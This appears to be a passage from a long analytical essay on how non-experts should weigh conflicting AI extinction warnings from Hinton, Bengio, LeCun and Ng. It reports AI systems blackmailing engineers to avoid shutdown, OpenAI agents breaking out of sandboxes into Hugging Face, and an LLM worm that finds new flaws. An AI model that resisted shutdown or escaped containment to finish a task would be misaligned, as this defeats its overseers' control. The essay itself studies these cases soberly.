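Ng also said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on almost every text available in both English and Chinese, yet translated far worse than people who had read a fraction as much. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and machine translation improved greatly. It is debatable whether the transformer is different enough to prove him right, because engineers still train it by backpropagation. Ng also predicted that half of search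 queries would use speech or images within five years (VentureBeat, 2014), but in 2019 most people still typed their queries.

In 2023, Bengio estimated that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043, so it will be some time before anyone can show that he was wrong. Hinton's estimate from that year is easy to misreport. The Croatian site tportal's *Nove crne prognoze 'kuma AI-a'* says he expected human-level AI in 20 to 50 years, or perhaps within 20. But in March 2023 he told CBS that he had expected it in 20 to 50 years until recently, and now expected it in 20 years or less. In May he revised this to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

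Hinton has misjudged timing in both directions. He expected AI to overtake radiologists too soon, and he admits he expected chatbots as capable as GPT-4 to take longer. Listeners therefore can't correct his dates just by adding a few years.

### The outage forecast

Hinton's latest prediction has a much closer deadline. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told The Guardian in November 2026, as quoted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. He thinks people could recover from such an event and that it might make world leaders pay attention. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, he means an AI attack on the electricity supply causing a massive power cut, or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He compared the break-in at Hugging Face to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which was less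 serious than Chernobyl.

The prediction fails if neither has happened by 31 December 2027. A blackout caused by a storm or an ordinary software fault wouldn't count, nor would an attack that engineers stopped in time. An attack by a human hacker who uses AI as a tool is a less clear case. If that counts, the prediction is considerably easier to fulfil, and we would learn little from it about whether AI systems are escaping control. The outcome also depends on how well banks and power companies protect themselves, which is not Hinton's field.

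### Eminent scientists of the past

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a much less famous physicist, read about the speech in London. He soon thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom and releases more neutrons, which strike more atoms. In 1942 Szilard and Enrico Fermi were part of the team that produced a chain reaction in Chicago.

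Stuart Russell tells this story as a warning against dismissing the dangers of AI. But Rutherford was speaking within his specialty, as the leading expert on the nucleus. He was right that the methods of 1933 used more energy than they released. He wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one, a mistake the founder of a field can make as easily as an outsider.

Someone who trusted the chemist Linus Pauling on medicine, which was outside his specialty, because of his eminence would have been largely wrong about vitamin C but right that nuclear fallout causes cancer. In *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* (1970), he recommended large daily doses to prevent colds. *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold* (Hemilä and Chalker, 2013) pooled 29 trials with more than 11,000 participants and found that regular supplements do not stop most people from catching colds, though they shorten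 adults' colds by about 8 percent. In the 1950s, Pauling had campaigned against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, warning that the fallout would cause cancer and birth defects. Scientists now broadly accept that it caused cancers.

Frederick Seitz was a solid-state physicist and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how, from the late 1970s, he helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute tens of millions of dollars for medical research. In 1998 he wrote a letter supporting a petition that denied there was convincing evidence of dangerous global warming. He signed the letter as a past president of the Academy, and the article enclosed with it resembled one from the Academy's journal. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition, which eventually had more than 31,000 signatures. Seitz's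 case is a reason to ask who is paying a scientist and whether the people on a long list of signatories have studied the subject.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 is the closest parallel to the 2023 extinction statement. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They had consulted experts and reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". The physicists among them understood the bombs, but their expertise didn't cover how to prevent a war. Governments have not abolished war, but no nuclear war has followed, and only a nuclear war could test the warning. The manifesto may have helped prevent one, since it led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

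These cases can't show how often eminent scientists are wrong outside their fields. That would require a list of everything they have claimed outside those fields, including the dull, correct statements now forgotten. If Nobel laureates had made 1,000 such claims and 900 were true, a critic could still fill a book with the 100 false ones.

### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events, and gathered more than 80,000 estimates over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, they did little or no better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own areas than other experts. The experts journalists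 consulted most were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues, perhaps because a confident person with one big theory makes a better interview.

Tetlock's findings are a reason for caution about any famous forecaster, including Ng and LeCun. But he studied forecasts of political and economic events, and his experts were not judging technology they had helped to invent. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks probably helps him predict the next few years of AI more than a diplomat's knowledge helps predict the next election.

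Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute. In a tournament it held in 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. Another question, which has since been resolved, was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that it would happen by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) finds that the median expert still seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

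So Bengio and Hinton had good reason to shorten their timelines in 2023, even though many forecasters had not. But the results come mostly from tests, and the radiologists' experience suggests that AI can improve rapidly on tests without replacing people at work nearly as fast. Extinction is even further from what tests measure. The institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on extinction.

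Waiting for the outcome won't help much either. Researchers often score a forecast by (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives the next decade, someone who gave extinction in that period a 10 percent chance scores 0.01, and someone who called it impossible scores 0. That difference is far too small to show who had better judgement.

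## What do LeCun and Ng argue, and what do appeals to them rest on?

LeCun misjudged what chatbots could learn, and Ng may have misjudged how far off human-level AI is. But either could still be right that AI won't cause human extinction. Both have given reasons for rejecting the extinction claim, and those reasons deserve the same scrutiny as Hinton's and Bengio's.

### LeCun on the drive to dominate

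In April 2023 LeCun called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily", according to the New Statesman. He thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. People want to dominate one another because their ancestors lived in groups where high rank brought food and mates, so evolution favoured the desire for rank. Intelligence alone doesn't produce that desire. He often cites orangutans, which are very intelligent but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling each other. A machine has no such ancestors, so he sees no reason for it to want power.

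LeCun also proposes a system that would use a model of the world to predict where each possible series of actions leads, then choose the series with the lowest total penalty. Roughly, it would minimise C₁ + C₂, where C₁ is high if the system fails at its task and C₂ is high if it breaks a rule, such as a rule against injuring people. The system would check these rules every time it made a plan, whereas a chatbot's rules are only tendencies it acquired in training, so users can sometimes talk it out of them.

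Hinton replies that a machine needs no inherited desire for power to pursue it as a subgoal, because power is useful for almost any goal. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a talk in which Hinton pointed to AI systems that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

LeCun's point about evolution is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence breeds ambition, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on that idea. The guardrails are a better answer, if someone can write them. A computer has to calculate C₂ from its own predictions, and a capable planner will find actions that keep C₂ low, including some that hurt people in ways the formula doesn't measure. LeCun expects engineers to find and close such gaps in weak systems before anyone builds strong ones. He and Hinton therefore disagree more about whether people will correct their mistakes in time than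 about whether machines have instincts.

### What language models lack

LeCun also doubts that current methods can produce a machine capable of taking over. He compared a language model with a four-year-old in a January 2024 interview, TIME's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*. The model learns from about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much as the model. LeCun concludes that a machine must learn how the world works largely by watching it, and that AI will have to reach the level of a cat before it reaches ours.

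The comparison overstates how much information the child receives, because each moment of vision is almost identical to the one before. LeCun thinks this repetition helps, since it lets a learner work out what to expect next. But children born blind also learn how objects behave, without any of those 10¹⁵ bytes, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

Even if LeCun is right about language models, other kinds of AI might still be dangerous. Hinton and Bengio worry about machines more capable than today's, and LeCun expects people to build such machines eventually. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, because he considers language models a dead end. World models are meant to predict what happens in the physical world, and he hopes they will supply what he thinks language models lack. If AMI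 Labs succeeds, he will have one less reason to be calm. His argument about language models is therefore mainly a reason to expect human-level AI later, and he needs his other arguments to show that it will be safe.

### Gradual progress and jet engines

LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually, in many separate areas, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity (iNews24). If he is right, engineers will see failures in weak machines first. He added that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

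In 2023, LeCun compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable by building them, studying the failures and improving the design, and theory in 1930 could not have replaced that work. This is a serious objection to anyone who wants proof of safety before the machine exists.

Bengio disagrees with LeCun mainly about speed. He reminded senators in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that in 2019 the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten. Many small improvements can add up to a large change in a few years, and if AI takes over AI research, the next change could come even faster. LeCun has no comparable evidence that progress will stay slow enough for engineers to keep up.

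Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agrees with LeCun that there may be a safe way to build advanced AI, but asks what would stop half the world from building it unsafely. With jets, the law helps prevent this. Regulators must approve an engine before airlines may use it, and can ground every aircraft of a type after a crash. LeCun prefers to regulate particular uses of AI and leave research alone, according to the French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). LeCun's comparison with jets better supports Hinton's proposal to test models before release.

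### Ng on the missing mechanism

Ng first objected that nobody had explained to him how extinction would happen. A week after the extinction statement appeared, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that he worried about biased systems, lost jobs and concentrated power, but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He cited past panics about new technology, including a fear that elevators caused brain fever. He also said he respected Hinton and Bengio, and so felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagreed with him.

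Past panics about technology are weak evidence that fears about AI are mistaken, because people have also been too relaxed about some new technologies, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. Ng's request for a mechanism is a much stronger objection. Unless someone can describe how a disaster would unfold, nobody can estimate its probability well or know which precaution would prevent it.

In his essay on rogue systems the month before, Bengio had described several ways that people might lose control of AI. He said less about how a loss of control would lead to everyone's death. People who fear extinction often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner is sure because he knows he is in a contest with a far better player, and Ng disputes that AI will be in a contest with humanity at all.

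That December, Ng told a Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). This is a million times smaller than the 10 percent that Hinton has called not unreasonable for a single decade. Failing to see a mechanism is a good reason for a low estimate, but to go as low as one in 10 million, Ng has to be almost certain that he hasn't missed one.

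He does take some specific mechanisms seriously. After the forum he wrote *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, about how AI might help someone carry out a biological weapons attack and how people could prevent it.

Ng's second argument is that engineers learn to control a technology by repeatedly finding and fixing its problems. At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, he said that people can't control aeroplanes perfectly but have learned to control them pretty well this way. He thinks AI is in the middle of the same process (NDTV Profit (2026)).

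When an aeroplane crashes, investigators examine the wreckage and manufacturers change the design, so later flights are safer. Nobody could learn from human extinction in this way, so Ng's argument depends on earlier, smaller accidents being similar enough to the catastrophe that fixing their causes would prevent it. That may be the case if the danger comes from ordinary faults that gradually get worse. But a system might behave well only while it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, and its makers would then have no faults to fix until it was strong.

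Software can also spread in a way that aeroplanes can't. Hinton described University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses a language model when he shared a stage with Ng and Fei-Fei Li in Las Vegas in August 2026. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw in every machine, so one repair stops it, but this one finds new flaws as it spreads. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Ng acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but objected to the story that AI is becoming "a separate species that could take over the world".

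### What Ng and Hinton agreed on in 2023

Hinton was one of the people Ng consulted after his letter. In a conversation Ng shared on Twitter in June 2023, they agreed that AI researchers needed something like the consensus climate scientists have reached. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, Hinton's reason was that when researchers hold diverse opinions, other people can pick whichever suits their agenda.

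They also agreed that researchers should start by settling whether chatbots understand what they write or merely reproduce statistical patterns. Hinton thinks they understand. A network turns each word into a set of features and predicts the next word from how these features interact, which he believes is much like what a brain does. Ng wrote afterwards that both of them thought AI models understand the world. Ng is therefore closer to Hinton than to LeCun on a central technical question, although he and LeCun reach the same conclusion about extinction.

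Ng and Hinton did not reach the hoped-for consensus. Unlike climate scientists, who had decades of temperature records to argue over, they were arguing about machines nobody had built. By that October they were publicly disputing whether big technology companies had invented the fear of extinction.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

Neither LeCun nor Ng changed his mind after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed environments that keep a program away from other computers. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, also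 quotes him calling the incidents "totally preventable".

Ng told Bloomberg TV in September that the fear of extinction was "much more science fiction than science". NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that he accepted there were risks, including from AI's skill at hacking, but saw them as practical engineering problems. In New Delhi he applied this view to the Hugging Face incident and credited OpenAI with now taking its agents' security much more seriously. He said people should blame whoever runs the AI, as they would blame a person who dented a wall and not the hammer. He worries that companies will otherwise excuse themselves by saying "my rogue AI did it."

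LeCun and Ng are probably right that a better sandbox would have prevented the break-in, and they may be right about who is to blame. But OpenAI needed the sandbox because its agents might do something harmful in pursuit of a task, and they did. LeCun's description of agents carrying out their instructions is also quite close to Hinton's fear of robots that go wrong by pursuing the goals people gave them. In Las Vegas, Hinton said that AIs were doing things people did not intend. His description and LeCun's can both be true, because an agent can do its assigned task by means its makers would have forbidden.

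So the incident is a real test of whether capable agents will cross boundaries to complete a task and whether a leading company can contain them. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents weren't trying to take power from humanity and people regained control of them. A sceptic can fairly treat it as one of the small accidents that engineers learn from.

LeCun's criticism of AI companies weakens one part of his own case. He told Forlini that many of them lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that, in the same week, an OpenAI safety researcher gave this weakness as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. If the companies building the most powerful systems are bad at basic containment, we have less reason to be confident that engineering will keep those systems safe. LeCun can reply that this kind of incompetence is easy to fix, but he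 can't assume the engineering will be good while he describes the engineers as incompetent.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

LeCun and Ng also have an explanation for why so many people in the industry disagree with them. In New Delhi, Ng said that people make frightening claims to get publicity, to persuade investors that their company's technology is very powerful, and to obtain rules that hurt their competitors.

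The last of these is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Suppose a new law requires $20 million of safety tests for each large model. A company that has spent billions on training can easily pay, but a university that wants to release a similar model for free cannot, so the law removes a competitor. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that LeCun worries about regulatory capture more than extinction. Ng made the charge of regulatory capture in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) and extended it to non-profits, which he said have a financial incentive to keep people afraid. He accepted that some of the people who promote such fears are sincere.

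Some evidence supports the charge against chief executives. When Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement, Fortune (2023) observed that it made their technology sound powerful without requiring any action that would limit them. Altman was asking Congress for a licensing system at the time. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC in 2026 that some of the alarm from AI companies could be marketing before they sell shares to the public.

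The evidence for an effect is weaker. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in AI investment. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, almost eight times the previous year's total, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people both more eager to invest and more worried. They also note that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Uuk has an interest too, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, but readers can check the argument without trusting him.

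The theory of regulatory capture also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which applied only to the most expensive models. Hinton said in Las Vegas that all industries would like not to be regulated, and gave tobacco as an example. He and Ng may both be right, because a company can support a rule that mainly burdens its competitors and still oppose one that burdens itself.

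LeCun and Ng don't quite agree on the motive for the warnings either. Ng attributes them to calculation. LeCun has told people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as Capacity reports. But he also called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and described Amodei as "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. Forlini mentions reports that some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Marketing doesn't explain those fears, though they could be sincere and still be mistaken.

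### Who gains from being believed?

If Altman's stake in the outcome is a reason to doubt him, then a similar stake is a reason to doubt anyone else. The table shows what each person stands to gain and the best evidence that he would hold his view without that incentive.

| Who | What he gains if people believe him | Evidence that he would say it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Attention and support for his campaign | He gave up a senior post at Google, though he was ready to retire |
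| Bengio | Donations to LawZero | He warned about extinction two years before he founded it |
| LeCun | Lighter regulation, and investors who doubt language models | He held the same view while at Meta and after leaving |
| Ng | Lighter regulation, and free models for the companies he funds | He dismissed the danger in 2015, before he had a fund |
| Altman and Amodei | Publicity, investment and rules that suit large companies | Both have called for slower development, which could cost them sales but might also protect their lead |

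Ng had said that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with free software. In October 2023, Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this didn't fit a theory of corporate conspiracy (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He later told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75, which weakens this evidence, though he still no longer has an AI company's product to sell.

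O'Brien (2023) noted in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Bengio is the only one of the pioneers who never took a job with a technology giant. Ng's charge against non-profits applies to Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, which depends on donors who take the danger seriously, but it can't explain why Bengio changed his mind in 2023.

LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, which released many of its models for anyone to download. Rules against such releases would have hurt the company. His views did not soften when he left, so loyalty to Meta can't fully explain them. But AMI Labs gives him a new interest, because its investors are betting that he is right about language models. Ng attended the Senate forum as managing general partner of AI Fund, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and the fund published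 his testimony on its website. Start-ups like those he backs benefit from free models and light regulation.

The charge therefore applies best to the executives, because all three motives Ng describes apply to someone who sells access to a powerful model and none applies well to a retired professor. LeCun and Ng have clearer commercial interests than Hinton does, though these favor understating AI risk rather than exaggerating it, as they accuse others of doing.

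None of this shows who is right. If a company that sells flood barriers warns that a river is about to rise, a sensible householder checks the river. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. Likewise, if commercial interest fully explained LeCun and Ng's reassurance, readers should ignore it, but they would have learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

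### Applying the same standard to both sides

Journalists appeal to the sceptics' authority much as they appeal to Hinton's. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) recommends LeCun to people frightened by AI and mentions his 40 years in the field. Capacity's reporter calls him arguably one of AI's architects and thinks his disagreement is so significant for that reason. Both articles use his credentials in building AI to support conclusions about its dangers.

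A critic who discounts Hinton and Bengio because building neural networks taught them little about politics or business can't then quote LeCun or Ng as an expert, since the same objection applies to them. When LeCun says that engineers will make AI safe in time, he is predicting how companies will behave, and his research on convolutional networks didn't teach him that.

LeCun has argued that the people terrified of human-level AI are rarely the people who build AI models. But if building models qualifies him to judge the danger, Hinton and Bengio are qualified too, and they warn about it. Anyone who trusts Hinton because he helped invent deep learning also has to give LeCun some credit for the same reason.

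LeCun has applied this standard to himself on another subject. Business Today's *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'* reports that when Amodei predicted that AI would destroy many jobs, LeCun told people on X not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me on this topic", and to listen instead to economists who had spent their careers studying it. This was good advice, but LeCun has not given it about extinction, which also depends on economics, politics and computer security.

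Readers can treat the four men alike and still give them different weight on different questions, since Bengio has done the most safety research and the others know large companies better. A critic can also fairly ask for stronger support from anyone who makes a stronger claim, whether that is a scientist who has "zero concerns" or one who is sure that disaster is coming.

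## How far should a non-expert's belief move when the pioneers disagree?

Hinton and Bengio think advanced AI might cause human extinction, but LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, says he isn't worried at all. A reader who can't check their claims still has to decide how much to believe. *Experts*, a philosophy paper by Goldman (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests, and their track records.

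### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Experts' arguments usually contain many esoteric statements, so a novice can seldom judge them directly. But he can notice when one expert answers every objection and her rival leaves several unanswered. The first expert probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether her answers are right. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater can produce those without knowing much.

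A non-expert can follow much of the argument about extinction, including Hinton's claim that power helps with almost any goal and Ng's that engineers learn from small accidents. A careful reader can also find gaps on both sides. LeCun's point about orangutans doesn't answer Hinton's claim about power, and Bengio has said more about how people might lose control of AI than about how everyone would then die. But a reader still can't check how training shapes a system's goals, and a lot depends on that.

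Counting the experts on each side seems easier, but Goldman shows why it can mislead. A guru may have thousands of followers who believe whatever he believes, and their agreement adds nothing to his word. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio of their combined testimony is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

When two scientists, X and Y, both believe a claim H, the strength of the evidence from their beliefs is P(X | H) / P(X | not H) multiplied by P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H). P(X | H) is the probability that X believes the claim if it is true, and P(Y | X and H) is the probability that Y also believes it, given that X does and that it is true. If Y always copies X, the second fraction is 1 and Y adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, as long as he is equally likely to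 agree when X is wrong. Y's agreement is evidence for the claim only if he would have been less likely to agree with X about a false one.

Y could meet this condition by reaching his belief separately, like a second eyewitness. He could also meet it by checking X's reasons for flaws that X had missed and finding none. Bengio's replies to his critics suggest that he has done something like this second kind of checking.

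Goldman treats degrees and other credentials as appraisals, because the people who award them check that the recipient knows the field's basic methods and facts. Credentials don't help much in choosing between the pioneers. ACM honoured Hinton, Bengio and LeCun together for the same achievement, and Hinton's Nobel was also for work on neural networks. No institution awards a qualification in judging extinction risk, and it isn't clear what such a qualification would test.

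An expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun and Ng have clearer commercial interests than Hinton, which counts slightly in his favour. Goldman is more concerned about biases shared by a whole field, because experts with the same bias will also confirm one another's mistakes. AI researchers may prefer to think their work is harmless, as Bengio admits he did. Safety researchers may find it easier to raise money if people think the danger is great.

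Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, most people could only guess whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such statements right shows non-experts that she has expertise. The four scientists' predictions about what AI can do can be checked this way, and their record is mixed, but a forecast of extinction can't be, since nobody would be left to confirm it.

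### Watson's case for suspending judgement

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, doubts that the public can settle disagreements between experts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British government advisers recommended against vaccinating children aged 12 to 15 because they were uncertain about the vaccine's safety, while the American public health agency recommended it. Watson thinks that when specialists in the same field disagree about a fact, they cancel each other out, and non-experts should suspend judgement until the specialists settle the matter. Non-experts also shouldn't let amateurs break the tie, because only a genuine expert can cancel out another expert.

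Watson also thinks people can fake the signs of trustworthiness. Lists such as Goldman's may help someone choose an accountant or a carpenter, but they become less reliable as the stakes rise. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling an expert question themselves, but criticises his alternative of rating the experts.

Watson's advice to suspend judgement is sensible for a reader who wants to know whether Hinton or LeCun is right. But people who suspend judgement about a danger easily end up acting as if it didn't exist, as they would if they agreed with LeCun. Governments can't wait for agreement either. British ministers authorised the vaccine a few days after their advisers reported, because they also had to consider children's mental health and missed schooling. Watson's argument that disagreeing experts' authority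 cancels out also fits AI imperfectly, because the pioneers disagree partly about how companies and states will behave, and they have little authority on those questions.

Watson more usefully suggests that a non-expert ask an expert she already trusts in a neighbouring field, who will know something about the work in question. A reader with a friend in computer security could ask him whether LeCun is right that a better sandbox would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. The friend couldn't tell her whether AI will cause extinction, but he could check one part of the argument, and she already knows how reliable he is.

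### A worked example

People who can't settle a question still have some degree of confidence in each answer, and probability theory can show how testimony should change that confidence. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the risk of extinction from AI is serious. She thinks a leading scientist would endorse this claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, so an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2. The probabilities of refusing are then 0.4 and 0.7 respectively, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

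To update her belief, she converts it to odds, multiplies by each ratio and converts back. Her starting odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If Hinton and Bengio endorse the claim independently and LeCun refuses, her new odds are 0.053 × 2 × 2 × 0.57, or about 0.12. Her new probability is 0.12/1.12, or about 11 percent.

If Hinton and Bengio both took their view from the same source and would have repeated it whether or not it was right, their two endorsements count as one. The table covers this case and the case where the reader consults other people.

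| Testimony | Combined ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio endorse independently, LeCun refuses | 2.29 | 11% |
| Hinton and Bengio share one source, LeCun refuses | 1.14 | 6% |
| Hinton and Bengio endorse independently, LeCun and Ng refuse | 1.31 | 6% |
| Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorse independently, LeCun and Ng refuse | 2.61 | 12% |

Adding Ng to the group almost cancels the effect of the endorsements, and adding Russell restores it, even though the facts about AI are the same in each case. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun seem like a natural panel because they shared the Turing Award. A campaigner who says that two of the three pioneers are worried is therefore using a sample chosen by a prize committee, which did not select them to judge extinction risk.

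Even 11 percent confidence that the risk is serious is a modest belief, and it differs from an 11 percent chance of extinction. If "serious" means a 10 percent chance of extinction, that confidence adds only about 1 percentage point to the reader's estimate of extinction risk.

The result also depends heavily on how likely she thought the claim was beforehand. Someone who started at 50 percent would move to about 70 percent after hearing the same three pioneers, and the two readers would still disagree.

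The likelihood ratios could be wrong too. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance. Experts are also vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If that holds for AI risk, every ratio is close to 1 and the reader should stay near 5 percent. This is probably too pessimistic about researchers' predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, because they get regular feedback on those, but it is more plausible for predictions of extinction, where they get none.

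The example also treats all refusals alike. LeCun has argued publicly against the extinction claim for years, which is stronger evidence of his opinion than a missing signature.

### Choosing the endorsers afterwards

So far the reader has known which experts she was consulting before she learned their views. Campaigners usually start with their own view and look for famous people who already share it.

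Suppose ten equally famous scientists judge the claim independently, and a campaigner quotes two who endorse it. With the same illustrative numbers, he could find at least two endorsers more than 99 percent of the time if the claim were true, and 85 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.17, and the reader's belief rises from 5 percent to just under 6 percent. If she then learned that the other eight had all refused to endorse the claim, her belief would fall to about 0.2 percent.

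*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists estimates by worried experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, says doom is 70 percent likely. Hendrycks says more than 80 percent, although he had said about 20 percent two years earlier. The page shows that some informed people hold such views, but not how common those views are, because a list assembled to illustrate concern will leave out people like Ng. Sceptics' articles that quote only LeCun and Ng have the same fault.

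### What broader surveys add

A survey reduces this problem because the researchers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. In late 2023, AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, invited thousands of people who had published in at least one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

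By this measure, Hinton is closer to ordinary AI researchers than Ng is. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent is two to four times the survey's median, while Ng's one in 10 million is 500,000 times smaller than the median. LeCun's "zero concerns" also looks unusual. This undermines the idea that Hinton and Bengio are eccentrics in a field where others see no danger, though it doesn't show that Hinton is right.

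Only about 15 percent of the people AI Impacts invited took part. If 45 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, they made up about 7 percent of everyone invited, and nobody knows what those who didn't take part would have said. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but researchers who think the subject is silly may also have wanted to say so.

The answers also depended on wording. Some respondents estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent when the question covered every way AI could cause such an outcome, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely. Many respondents were probably guessing, and Field's survey suggests that most AI researchers have read little about safety.

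A 5 percent median can also support very different headlines. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog pointed out that citing a 5 percent risk isn't an attempt to show that extinction is likely. The commenter thought this distinction mattered greatly because people should treat an unlikely threat differently from a near certainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same panel repeatedly. The panel includes economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and people from AI companies, a good mix for a question that spans so many fields. Repeated questions also let the institute see whose forecasts come true. But the institute selects the experts it invites, and those who keep answering may differ from those who drop out. The panel forecast in 2026 that artificial general intelligence will probably exist before 2100, which addresses only the part of the extinction claim about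 whether people will build such machines.

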